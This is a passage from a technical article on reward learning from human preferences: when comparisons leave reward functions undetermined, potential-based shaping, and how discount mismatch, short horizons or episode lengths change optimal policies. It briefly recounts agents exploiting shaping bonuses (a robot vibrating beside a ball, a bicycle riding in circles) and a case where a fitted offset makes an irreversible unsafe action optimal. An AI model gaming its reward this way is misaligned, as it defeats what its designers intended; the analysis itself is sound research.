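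To read these theorems on the history tree, treat each history as a state, so that the reward becomes Markov. Complete trajectories are then terminal states, where nothing more happens and every reward is zero. A few assumptions change:

| | Skalse and colleagues' setting | History tree |
|---|---|---|
| Potential belongs to | states | histories |
| Length of an episode | infinite | finite |
| Discount factor | strictly between 0 and 1 | above 0, up to and including 1 |
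| Why the last potential drops out | it is zero at terminal states, and discounting shrinks it to nothing elsewhere | it is zero at every complete trajectory |
| Rewards outside the data | unreachable transitions | histories that cannot occur |

For γ below 1, the history theorem is thus a special case of the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, with a very large set of states. Undiscounted returns need the direct proof. Skalse and colleagues mention non-Markovian rewards only at the end of an appendix, as a broader space that would bring new invariances.

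Their proof also explains why the potential shrinks when the reward is Markov. It reads the balance forwards. If the changes along a whole trajectory sum to zero, what r′ has overpaid so far must equal what it will take back later:

Φ(hₜ) = −[D(hₜ₊₁) + γ D(hₜ₊₂) + γ² D(hₜ₊₃) + …],

and this holds for every way the episode might continue. If r and r′ are both Markov, the future changes depend on the present state and on what happens afterwards, so Φ cannot depend on anything else in the past. Two paths that meet in a state must arrive with the same balance. A history-dependent reward has no such meeting points, because two different histories never become the same history again.

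Moving reward between chance outcomes changes comparisons of complete trajectories. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin after A, and the reward is 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Making the reward 1 for both keeps the average but changes the return of every trajectory that includes the toss, and people's choices change with it. Skalse and colleagues call this move S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. It leaves the expected returns of actions unchanged, but their Theorem 3.9 does not allow it.

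### What the Markov assumption settles

The ambiguity almost disappears if the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and the step number, and people can compare every sequence of state-action pairs. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove this in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* by comparing two trajectories that differ only in the state-action pair at step t. The rewards at all other steps cancel, so with β = 1 the log-odds of preferring one trajectory over the other equal the difference between their rewards at step t.

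Repeating the swap identifies every difference between rewards at the same step. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are H(SA − 1) independent differences. Only one constant per step remains undetermined. For example, adding 5 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 5 from every reward at the second changes no return. If the constants do not sum to zero, every return shifts by the same amount. The potential Φ may therefore depend only on the number of steps that have passed.

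If the reward may depend on history, the same data do not determine how each return is split between steps. Suppose comparisons in a two-step task reveal returns of 3 for AA, 1 for AB, 2 for BA and 0 for BB, up to the shared constant. An analyst who assumes a reward for each action at each step concludes that A is worth 1 more than B at the first step and 2 more at the second. An analyst who allows history-dependence can propose first-step rewards of −2 for A and 4 for B, and second-step rewards of 5 for AA, 3 for AB, −2 for BA and −4 for BB. These give the same four returns, but they make A worth 6 less than B at the first step, a difference of 7 points from the first analyst's estimate. No comparison of complete trajectories can show which analyst is right.

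The returns in this task pass the check for a Markov reward, since the returns of AA and BB sum to 3, as do those of AB and BA. But the check uses only returns, so the second analyst's function passes it too. Failing the check would therefore show that no Markov reward fits, but the reward people actually have may not be Markov even when the returns pass.

How much freedom remains in choosing the reward function depends on how far back in the history its inputs can go. The table gives counts for reward functions over ten steps, with two possible actions at each step and no other observations. In every row except the first, the reward may also depend on the step number.

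| The reward may depend on | Rewards to set | Identified differences | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present action, with the same rule at every step | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The present action | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The last two actions | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| The last four actions | 126 | 63 | 63 |
| The whole history | 2,046 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

The forward-looking formula explains the pattern. If the reward depends on the last four actions, future rewards depend on at most three actions already taken, so the potential can depend on those three and on the step number. Half the dimensions are free in every row because there are two actions. But in the first two rows, a free change adds the same amount to both actions at a step, so the difference between them stays fixed. From the third row on, free changes can make one action look better or worse than the other.

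Drago and colleagues also assume that researchers can build any trajectory they like, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Without this assumption, comparisons can leave more than one constant per step undetermined, even for a Markov reward. Suppose the recipe's state records the first unit, so that the reward in the original example becomes Markov. Real episodes still provide only four trajectories and leave three free directions. The swap argument requires raters to judge a recording in which the cook chooses grams and then continues from the state that follows ounces. If the cook chooses ounces at the second step, this recording is worth 1 + 2 = 3 under the true reward and −2 − 2 = −4 under the function with moved rewards, so raters' answers would distinguish the two functions. No real episode looks like this, and for a reward on histories the recording makes no sense, because a history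 that contains ounces at the first step cannot also contain grams there.

Drago and colleagues' own case for the Markov assumption is that learning without it takes too many comparisons. If each trajectory can have an arbitrary value, each of the (SA)^H trajectories has to appear in at least one comparison, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In the ten-step tree with two actions, connecting all 1,024 trajectories takes at least 1,023 comparisons, compared with ten for a reward that depends on the action and the step. Each comparison would have to reveal its probability exactly. Drago and colleagues add that a Markov approximation to non-Markovian preferences can perform only slightly worse. The size of the loss depends on the task, and in the recipe example the agent can lose a third of the optimal return with the best Markov fit.

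### Where potentials come from

Potentials entered reinforcement learning to solve a different problem. When rewards are rare, an agent learns slowly, so designers add bonuses for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Agents tend to exploit such bonuses. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a soccer robot that earned a bonus for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect rewards for approaching its goal. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that bonuses of the form

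F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the present state and s′ the next one, never change which policies are optimal. They considered tasks that run forever or stop in a single absorbing state, and they took the true reward as given. In preference learning the true reward is the unknown, and the same formula describes what the comparisons fail to reveal.

Later authors let the potential depend on more than the state. According to Forbes and colleagues, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) defined it on a state and the agent's next action. The sum along a trajectory then includes the potential of the first state and action, which differs between trajectories that begin differently. Their returns therefore shift relative to one another, and comparisons would reveal the change. Wiewiora and colleagues had to correct for the potential when the agent chose its actions. Devlin and Kudenko (2012)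 let the potential change with the time step, and Eck and colleagues (2016) defined it on the beliefs of an agent that cannot see the full state.

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used a potential that depends on the whole sequence of visited states. It equals a constant η times the number of subgoals the agent has reached, so the agent gets a bonus each time it reaches another. Their proof sums over an infinite future, where the final potential drops out, but in an episode that ends, the final potential can change the return. With η = 1 and no discounting, an agent that reaches three subgoals and stops collects 3 more points in bonuses than one that reaches none. Grzes (2017) proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step, whatever state the agent is in, so that the last reward subtracts the 3 points. The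 history theorem also requires the potential to be zero at the end of every trajectory.

Forbes and colleagues allow potentials that depend on any variable, including the agent's behaviour in earlier episodes. This covers novelty bonuses, which fade as the agent gets used to a place. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates signals that vary with the agent's situation from signals whose rule changes during training. A potential on histories is the first kind, since the same history always has the same potential.

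Forbes and colleagues also describe shaping as adding a bonus that depends only on the history so far, then subtracting it in full over one or more later steps. The amount subtracted is scaled up to offset discounting. They prove that every such scheme can be written as potential-based shaping.

Their proof of the converse, that every potential which preserves the optimal policies is a repayment scheme, has a gap. It assumes that no step cancels its own bonus entirely, but the final bonus must cancel itself because no later step can repay it. The converse also fails for a potential with a nonzero value at the start, which adds a constant to every return, because repaid bonuses always add up to zero. It does hold for changes that leave every return unchanged. Any such change D can be written as a repayment scheme that gives D as a bonus at every step before the last, then subtracts all those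 bonuses, with interest, at the last step. Because the discounted sum of D is zero along each trajectory, that subtraction equals the change D makes at the last step.

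## When moving reward between steps changes the optimal policy

If an agent maximises the expected return of complete trajectories, moving reward between steps does not change which policy is best. Real agents often maximise something slightly different. They may discount more heavily than the raters do, look only a few steps ahead, or ignore the past when they estimate an action's value. The choice of reward function within an equivalence class can then determine how they behave.

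### Why the optimum normally survives

Redistribution by a potential Φ adds the same constant, −Φ(h₀), to every trajectory's return, so it shifts every policy's expected return equally. This holds for any transition probabilities, even if they change after the raters have finished, provided no new trajectories become possible.

It applies to each policy separately, so it also determines which policy is best within a restricted set, such as the policies without memory. In the recipe example, suppose the first unit is random, with a 60% chance of grams (A), and a cook must choose the second unit without knowing the first. Always choosing A averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, and always choosing B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Under the moved rewards from the previous section, always choosing A still averages 0.6 × (−2 + 5) + 0.4 × (4 − 4) = 1.8. A cook who remembers the first unit would average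 2.6 under either function.

The ranking of actions also survives in the middle of an episode. Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows some fixed policy. From h onwards the potentials cancel as before, except for the one at h itself, so

Q′(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Φ(h).

The subtraction is harmless because Φ(h) does not depend on the action the agent is about to take.

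Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, a method for learning from delayed rewards, prove a similar result for whole decision processes. They define a sequence-Markov decision process as one with Markov transitions and a Markov policy, but with a reward that may depend on history. They then compare two processes that differ only in their rewards:

- The processes are return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected return in both.
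- They are strictly return-equivalent if, under every policy, each episode also has the same expected return in both, where an episode is a full sequence of states and actions.

Strict return-equivalence implies return-equivalence, because a policy's expected return is an average over episodes. Return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies, because expected return alone determines how policies rank. Redistribution creates a strictly return-equivalent process, so the original process and the redistributed one have the same optimal policies (their Theorem 1). The definitions cover only Markov policies, but the proof works for all policies.

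The coin toss from the previous section, worth 2 for heads and 0 for tails, shows how the two definitions differ. Rewarding either side with 1 instead gives a process that is return-equivalent but not strictly return-equivalent. The expected returns match only while the coin is fair. If heads comes up 70% of the time, the original rewards average 1.4 and the new ones still average 1.

### The conditions behind the proof

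The proof assumes four things about how the agent uses the reward:

- It discounts with the same factor that the return had when the reward was fitted to the comparisons.
- Its episodes end where the compared trajectories ended.
- It counts every reward up to the end of the episode.
- It finds the true maximum.

All four ensure that the agent optimises complete returns, the only thing that redistribution preserves. If an episode stops early, for instance, it may miss a later reward that would have cancelled an earlier one.

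### A different discount factor

Suppose people's choices follow undiscounted returns, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for their clips, but the agent trains with a discount factor of 0.5. In the recipe example, its discounted returns are:

| Trajectory | Undiscounted return | True rewards, discount 0.5 | Moved rewards, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 |
| AB | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 |
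| BA | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| BB | 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

With the true rewards, the agent chooses AA by 2 to 1. With the moved rewards, it chooses BB by 3 to 0.5, although BB has the lower true return with or without discounting. Both reward functions predict the same choices by raters, but the agent's behavior depends on which one the fitting procedure happens to return.

To see how large the effect can be, write γ for the discount factor used in fitting and δ for the agent's. Adding up the changes γ Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ) with weights 1, δ, δ² and so on leaves

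G′(τ) − G(τ) = −Φ(h₀) + (γ − δ) [Φ(h₁) + δ Φ(h₂) + … + δ^(T−2) Φ(h_(T−1))],

where both returns use δ. If δ = γ, the bracket disappears. Otherwise each trajectory gains or loses an amount that depends on the potentials along its path, and comparisons leave those potentials free. In the example, the bracket contains only Φ(h₁). With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, AA loses 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and BB gains 0.5 × 4 = 2, as in the table.

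With these potentials, the agent switches to BB once δ falls below 6/7 (about 0.86). With larger potentials, a much smaller mismatch is enough to cause the switch. At δ = 0.99, for example, the agent starts with B whenever Φ(B) exceeds Φ(A) by more than 100. The potentials don't affect the final choice. BA and BB share the potential Φ(B), so the agent always prefers BB to BA.

Potentials must be smaller in long episodes because, with discounting, a bonus outweighs an equal penalty that comes much later. Suppose an agent earns 10 points at the first step and loses 10 points a hundred steps later. Without discounting, the two cancel. With δ = 0.99, the loss counts for only 3.7, so the agent gains 6.3 from any course of action that triggers both.

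The simplest remedy is to use the same discount factor in fitting and training. If the agent must use δ, the designer can instead multiply the reward at step t by (γ/δ)^(t−1), which restores the original weights. In the example, this doubles the second-step rewards, so AA is again worth −2 + 0.5 × 10 = 3. But it also cancels the agent's discounting. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.99, the multiplier at step 1,000 is about 23,000, which is a problem if the designer introduced discounting to keep distant rewards from dominating.

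### Looking only a few steps ahead

An agent that picks the larger immediate reward starts with A under the true rewards, where A gives 1 and B gives 0. Under the moved rewards it starts with B, where B gives 4 and A gives −2. It then chooses B again, because −2 is greater than −4, and ends with a true return of 2 instead of 3.

In general, an agent that adds up the next n rewards after history hₜ finds that redistribution has changed the total by

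γⁿ Φ(hₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(hₜ).

The second term is the same for every option, but the first is a potential that depends on where the agent will be after n steps. If the agent plans to the end of the episode, that potential is zero. If it stops earlier, it acts as though each option came with a bonus that later rewards never cancel.

Some potentials can make a short-sighted agent act optimally. Suppose the potential of each history is the highest total true reward still available after it. In the example, the potential is 2 after either A or B. The reward at the first step is then 3 for A and 2 for B, and the reward at the second is 0 if the action repeats the first and −2 otherwise. An agent that looks one step ahead now chooses AA. If all the reward came at the end, this agent would have no reason to prefer A at the first step.

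Arjona-Medina and colleagues aim for a related arrangement, in which the expected future reward is always zero. For a fixed policy, they prove that this happens exactly when the expected reward at each step equals the change in expected return since the previous step:

E[Rₜ₊₁ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows them, and q is the expected return under the policy in the original process, where the whole return arrives at the end. If the agent in the recipe example picks at random, its expected return is 2 after A and 1 after B. The redistributed rewards are therefore 2 for A and 1 for B at the first step, then +1 for repeating the action and −1 for switching at the second step. The second-step rewards average zero, so a learner can tell how good each first action is under this policy by comparing the first-step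 rewards, but another policy would need different rewards.

### Value functions that see only the current state

Many learning algorithms judge an action before the episode ends. They keep a value function, which estimates the rewards still to come, and add the action's immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. This method, called temporal-difference learning, relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the expected value of what follows.

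If the reward is Markov, the current state is enough for the estimate. Redistribution can make a Markov reward depend on history. In the other two-step task from the previous section, A earns 1 more than B at the first step and 2 more at the second, whatever came before. After redistribution, the rewards are −2 for a first A and 4 for a first B, then at the second step 5 for AA, 3 for AB, −2 for BA and −4 for BB.

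Suppose the value function sees only the step number and the action, and a fraction p of the episodes in its data start with A, independently of the second action. It estimates the second action A as

5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2,

and the second action B as 7p − 4. It correctly prefers A at the second step. But it then uses the same value, 7p − 2, after either first action:

| First action | Immediate reward | Estimated value of the next step | Total |
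|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 7p − 2 | 7p − 4 |
| B | 4 | 7p − 2 | 7p + 2 |

B is 6 ahead of A for every p, so the learner takes B and then A, for a return of 2 instead of 3, and more data cannot help. Taking B first adds 4 points to the first reward and subtracts them from the second, while taking A first subtracts 3 points from the first reward and adds them to the second. The value function averages over both histories, so it subtracts the same amount after either first action. In the formula Q′(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Φ(h), the correct value subtracts a different potential Φ(h) after each history, but a function of the state alone can subtract only one.

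A learner that judges the first action by the complete return of each episode, known as a Monte Carlo method, avoids this mistake. If the second action is A, it finds a total of 3 for a first A and 2 for a first B. But it can still go wrong at the second step if it learns from a store of old episodes. Suppose fifty came from a policy that takes A first and B second, each nine times in ten, and fifty came from a policy with the opposite habits. On average, the store contains 9 episodes of AA, 41 of AB, 41 of BA and 9 of BB. The average second-step reward is then

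- (9 × 5 − 41 × 2) / 50 = −0.74 for A
- (41 × 3 − 9 × 4) / 50 = 1.74 for B.

The learner concludes that B is the better second action, although A is worth 2 more than B after either first action. It makes this mistake because A usually follows a first B in this store, and the extra points given for a first B are subtracted from the reward for the second action.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this second error cannot occur if one Markov policy generated all the data. In that case, once the current state is known, the present action carries no information about the previous state and action. Past differences then shift the averages for all actions equally, so the ranking of the actions stays correct. The mixture of two policies violates this condition.

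Their Theorem A3 also shows that this problem is hard to avoid by choosing a better redistribution. In general, no Markov reward can make all expected future rewards zero, so a redistribution that does so must violate the ordinary Bellman equation. They prove this by counting equations. The expected reward at each step must be zero given any state and action at the step before. If there are at least as many earlier state-action pairs as later ones, and the transition matrix has full rank, only a reward of zero satisfies every equation. All the reward would then have to come at the first step, but later actions may also affect the return.

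One remedy is to give the value function the information that the reward uses, either as the whole history or as a memory that summarises it. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) describes the ordinary value function as ambiguous when rewards are non-Markov. It takes an intermediate approach and defines the value on stretches of a trajectory instead of single states and actions. It shows that fitting these values has exactly one solution for any data that cover every stretch, and that improving the policy with them works as it does in the Markov case. The other remedy is to keep the redistributed reward Markov, so that the state determines how much reward later steps will take back.

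### Advice that depends on the next action

Potential-based shaping caused a published error when researchers let the potential depend on the action. With Wiewiora and colleagues' potentials on pairs of states and actions, the bonus is

F = γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. From any step onwards these bonuses add up to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

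The recipe example shows what happens if it does not. Suppose choosing A at the second step has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. If the agent starts with A, the first step earns 6 when A follows and 1 when B follows, and the second step earns −3 for A and 0 for B. The returns are still 3 for AA and 1 for AB. But after the first A, an agent that compares only the remaining rewards picks B, because 0 is greater than −3. The 5 points for choosing A were already included in the first step's reward. Adding the potential back corrects the comparison, giving −3 + 5 = 2 for A and 0 for B.

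A history-dependent reward cannot behave like this, because a step's reward cannot depend on a later action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution with such a dependence non-causal, and note that an agent cannot use it directly to select the best action.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn arbitrary advice into a potential. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns the potential during training, using the negative of the advice as the reward. They claimed that the values with and without the bonus differ by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training, so if that potential is zero everywhere, the agent could act on its learned values.

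Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the faulty step. Starting the sum of bonuses at time t instead of time 0 gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a),

where Φₜ is the potential as it stands at time t. The correction with Φ₀ is valid only for the first state and action the agent ever encounters. By the time the agent has learned anything from the advice, Φₜ is no longer zero, and it differs between actions.

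The learning rule itself shows how serious this is. It pushes the potential towards

Φ(s, a) = −(advice for s, a) + γ × (average of Φ(s′, a′)).

Once this holds, the average bonus γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. The agent then trains on the task reward plus the advice, so bad advice can change the optimal policy just as it could if the designer had added it directly to the reward.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, the discount factor was 0.3, and a bad adviser gave 1 point for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can step into it for 1 point, or step away and back repeatedly. Stepping away and back earns a point every other move, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. Agents trained with the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but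 agents that added Φₜ back did. The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, so the failure had not shown up.

### Keeping the optimum is not the same as learning quickly

A learner that stops exploring can settle on different behaviour for two reward functions with the same optimal policy. Suppose it keeps a value estimate, initially zero, for each action after each history. After each step, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with the reward plus the highest estimate for the next step. It tries each of the two first actions once, then always takes the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random.

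With the true rewards in the recipe example, the first trials give estimates of 1 for A and 0 for B. The learner returns to A, finds that a second A earns 2, and settles on AA. With the moved rewards, the first trials give −2 for A and 4 for B. The learner returns to B and finds the negative rewards at the second step, which lower its estimate for B to 4 − 2 = 2. This is still above its estimate of −2 for A, so it never tries A again and settles on BB. Occasional random trials would eventually raise the estimate for A to −2 + 5 = 3, and the learner would return to the optimal AA.

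A 2003 result by Wiewiora, recounted by Bahrpeyma, explains the detour. For Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding a bonus based on a state potential has the same effect on learning as keeping the original reward and starting every estimate at its state's potential. On the history tree, moving the rewards is equivalent to starting both estimates after A at −3 and both after B at 4. The learner has to unlearn these starting values before it finds the best trajectory. If each potential were the true remaining value, the learner would start with the right value for each state. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence without qualification to neural networks or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

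Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps a reward is delayed. Even a poor redistribution of the reward preserves the optimal policy (their Theorem 1), but it can leave most of the delay in place.

In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how delayed reward affects learning by moving each reward a fixed number of steps later and giving any left over at the final step. In theory, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but strictly only if returns are undiscounted, because discounting penalises most rewards for the full delay but the last few for less. In one task, agents trained for a million steps did worse as the delay grew, and agents with memory did no better than those without. In a pole-balancing task, performance did not decline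 steadily with the delay, and agents still learned a nearly optimal policy.

When Behboudian and colleagues corrected potential-based advice, agents given good advice learned more slowly than agents given none. The potential became more negative as training went on, so adding back its latest value took away more than the earlier bonuses had given and discouraged the recommended actions. The researchers therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice only to bias the choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training.

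Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested that method and two potential-based methods on a harder task, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. None beat an agent that simply received a novelty bonus, although such a bonus, unlike the three methods, can change the optimal policy.

Forbes and colleagues also prove that some bonuses preserve the optimal policies while changing the returns of different actions by different amounts. These bonuses lie outside the equivalence class, so comparisons can detect them. The paper's method alters a bonus only where the bonus would change which actions are best, and it beat the plain novelty bonus in the game.

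## Offsets per step, per starting point and per shared prefix

Comparisons determine all returns up to one shared constant only if the comparison graph, which links trajectories that raters compare, is connected. Raters often compare only certain kinds of pairs, such as clips of equal length or replies to the same prompt. The graph then splits into separate pieces, each with its own free constant. If N trajectories form K pieces, comparisons identify N − K independent differences in return. A history-dependent reward can give trajectories any returns, so fixing the constant for one piece does not restrict the others.

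Whether the constants affect the optimal policy depends on what the agent controls. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the constants, and let P_π(k) be the probability that policy π produces a trajectory in piece k. The expected return becomes

J′(π) = J(π) + c₁ P_π(1) + c₂ P_π(2) + …

If the agent's choices cannot change these probabilities, every policy gains the same amount. If they can, each constant acts as a reward for ending up in a particular piece, and a large enough reward changes the optimal policy.

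### A constant on every step

Suppose the cook in the recipe example may stop after one quantity, but raters have compared only recipes with two. Subtracting 3 from the reward at every step lowers the returns of all four two-quantity recipes by 6, so no comparison between them changes. A recipe that stops after one quantity loses only 3, so its return rises by 3 relative to the others.

| Trajectory | True return | Return with −3 per step |
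|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | −3 |
| BB | 2 | −4 |
| AB | 1 | −5 |
| BA | 0 | −6 |
| Stop after A | 1 | −2 |
| Stop after B | 0 | −3 |

The best full recipe is now worth −3, and stopping after A is worth −2, so the agent stops. Any constant below −2 has this effect, while a positive constant can keep an agent going when it should stop.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the fitted reward is 2 points higher at every step, the robot instead earns 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both rewards fit comparisons between clips of equal length equally well. The paper calls tasks like this variable-horizon, meaning that the agent can follow trajectories of different lengths from at least one state.

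The constant can also determine whether an agent behaves safely. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) uses a grid world where an agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or take a longer path around the box. The reward is +1 for the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise, so the safe path scores 1 and the unsafe one 0. With 1 point subtracted per step, the safe path scores −6 and the unsafe one −5. These totals imply that the safe path takes seven steps and the unsafe one five, so adding any constant below −0.5 per step makes the unsafe path optimal.

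The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length. It is also harmless if episodes never end and the agent discounts, because it then adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return.

### Potentials must be zero wherever an episode can end

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of moving reward by a potential. Without discounting, subtracting 3 per step corresponds to a potential of 3 times the number of steps remaining. This potential is zero at the end of every full-length recipe, so comparisons of full recipes cannot reveal the subtraction. After one quantity the potential is still 3, so an agent that stops there loses 3 fewer points than one that finishes the recipe.

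An undetectable potential must be zero at every trajectory in the comparisons. To leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the true rewards are, it must also be zero at every history where the agent could end the episode, apart from the constant that all returns share. The potential with Φ(A) = −3 and Φ(B) = 4 breaks this rule. Under the rewards it produces, stopping after B is worth 4, more than the 3 for AA, so an agent trained on them writes one quantity in ounces and stops, for a true return of 0.

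History-dependence makes the problem larger because each unfinished history has its own potential. If nobody has compared an episode that stops at a given history, the value of stopping there can be any number. Consider again the tree with two actions at each of ten steps, and let the agent stop at any point, including before the first step:

| The reward may depend on | Raters compare | Free constants that affect stopping |
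|---|---|---|
| The present action, with the same rule at every step | Full-length episodes | 1 |
| The present action and the step number | Full-length episodes | 10 |
| The whole history | Episodes of equal length, at every length | 10 |
| The whole history | Full-length episodes | 1,023 |

The 1,023 constants are the free potentials counted earlier, where every episode ran to its end. They could not change the optimal policy in that setting, but each of them can when the agent is free to stop at any point.

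Grzes's rule for reward shaping, which sets the potential to zero at the last step, meets the same requirement. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rule also applies to the last state of an episode that training cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

Müller and Kudenko also show that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). For c = −3 and γ = 0.9, this potential is 30. Setting it to zero at the end of the episode changes the last reward by 0.9 × 0 − 30 = −30, where a plain constant would change it by −3. The −30 equals the discounted sum of losing 3 points at every step forever. The total discounted change is therefore the same whether the agent stops early or carries on, and the optimal policy does not change. Müller and Kudenko point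 out that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts left out the condition that the potential be zero at the end.

A designer who shapes a known reward can set the potential to zero at the end, but nobody can do that to the unknown gap between a fitted reward and the true one. Using the comparisons only for shaping avoids this problem. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, ask a vision language model which of two images looks closer to a goal, and fit a score to its answers. They rescale the score to lie between 0 and 0.9, set it to zero in terminal states and use it as a potential. The actual reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal, does not come from comparisons. Errors in the score, including an arbitrary offset, can then slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal. The method only works where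 someone can already specify what counts as success.

### How experiments have handled episodes of different lengths

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes because, they said, endings contain information about the task. When a simulated robot fell over, which would normally end the episode, they let the episode continue and added a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from feedback. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous game. If falling did end the episode and every step earned a small positive constant, a robot would learn to stay upright even if no rater had ever expressed a view on falling.

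They also normalised the fitted rewards to have a mean of zero, noting that the comparisons leave the offset undetermined. This sets the offset, but for a reason unrelated to what raters want. Suppose an agent always writes AA, earning 1 and then 2. Subtracting the mean of 1.5 turns these rewards into −0.5 and 0.5. Writing AA then has a return of 0, the same as writing nothing, although the true returns are 3 and 0. Frye and Feige make the same objection and add that tuning the mean by trial and error, separately for each task, would be a new form of unsafe exploration.

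Knox and colleagues list other methods that had the same effect, including an output function that keeps rewards within fixed limits and a penalty on large values. They note that the papers using these methods did not discuss the assumptions about people's goals that the methods involve. They think the common practice of forcing every task to a fixed length may be partly due to how badly the standard model performs when lengths vary.

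Their own remedy is to treat an ended episode as if it continued in a state where nothing happens and every reward is fixed at zero. A recipe that stops after A becomes a two-step recording, A followed by a blank step, and raters can compare it with AA. They still choose AA 88% of the time. The fit with −3 per step predicts 27%, because it cannot subtract 3 from the blank step's reward, so the data rule it out.

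Knox and colleagues generated 100 grid worlds in which an agent makes a delivery, and fitted rewards to simulated comparisons of three-step clips. When they left out the clips in which the episode ended early, the model that sums rewards found near-optimal policies less often. Leaving such clips out of a set of real human comparisons made its results much worse.

They call the remedy imperfect because it assumes that raters assign no value to the time after an episode ends. Suppose the raters think a cook who stops after one quantity can do something else worth 3 points. They then value stopping after A at 4 and prefer it to AA. With the blank step fixed at zero, the best fit is the reward with −3 per step. The agent stops after A, as the raters wanted, but the fitted reward for writing a quantity is now lowered by the value of the cook's time, which is wrong for a cook with nothing else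 to do.

Knox and colleagues also propose a model in which raters compare regret, which is how far behaviour falls short of the best available behaviour. In the standard model, raters compare sums of reward. Changing the constant can change which behaviour is best, and therefore the regret. Under the true rewards, for example, both the first A and the A that follows it are optimal, so raters who see the two steps as separate clips choose between them at random. With a constant of −3 per step, stopping would beat the second A by 1, and raters would choose the first A 73% of the time.

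Regret does not help if raters see only complete episodes from the same start. According to the paper, the two models then give identical probabilities in a deterministic task. The −3 raises the regret of all four full recipes by 1, so the differences stay the same. The regret model gets its advantage from clips that begin at different points, and it depends on raters being able to recognise the best behaviour from each point.

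### Different starting points

Raters of language models normally compare two replies to the same prompt. Suppose the user has already written the first quantity, in grams (A) or ounces (B), and the agent chooses only the second unit. Raters compare AA with AB, and BA with BB, but never a trajectory that starts with A with one that starts with B. Adding 4 to the returns of both BA and BB, which raises them from 0 to 4 and from 2 to 6, therefore changes none of the raters' answers.

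The agent's behaviour does not change either, because it does not choose the start. If 60% of users begin with grams, as in the earlier example, the constant adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the average of every policy:

| Policy for the second unit | True average | Average with 4 added to the B start |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first unit | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Always A | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Always B | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The same holds for any number of starts, provided the agent has no influence over which start it gets.

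Comparing fitted scores from different starts can mislead. Suppose that next month only 40% of users begin with grams, and the agent still matches their unit. Its average true reward falls from 2.6 to 2.4, while its average fitted reward rises from 4.2 to 4.8. A developer tracking the fitted score would report progress. One who keeps only replies with fitted scores above 3, perhaps to reuse as training examples, would keep BA, the worst of the four recipes, and discard AA.

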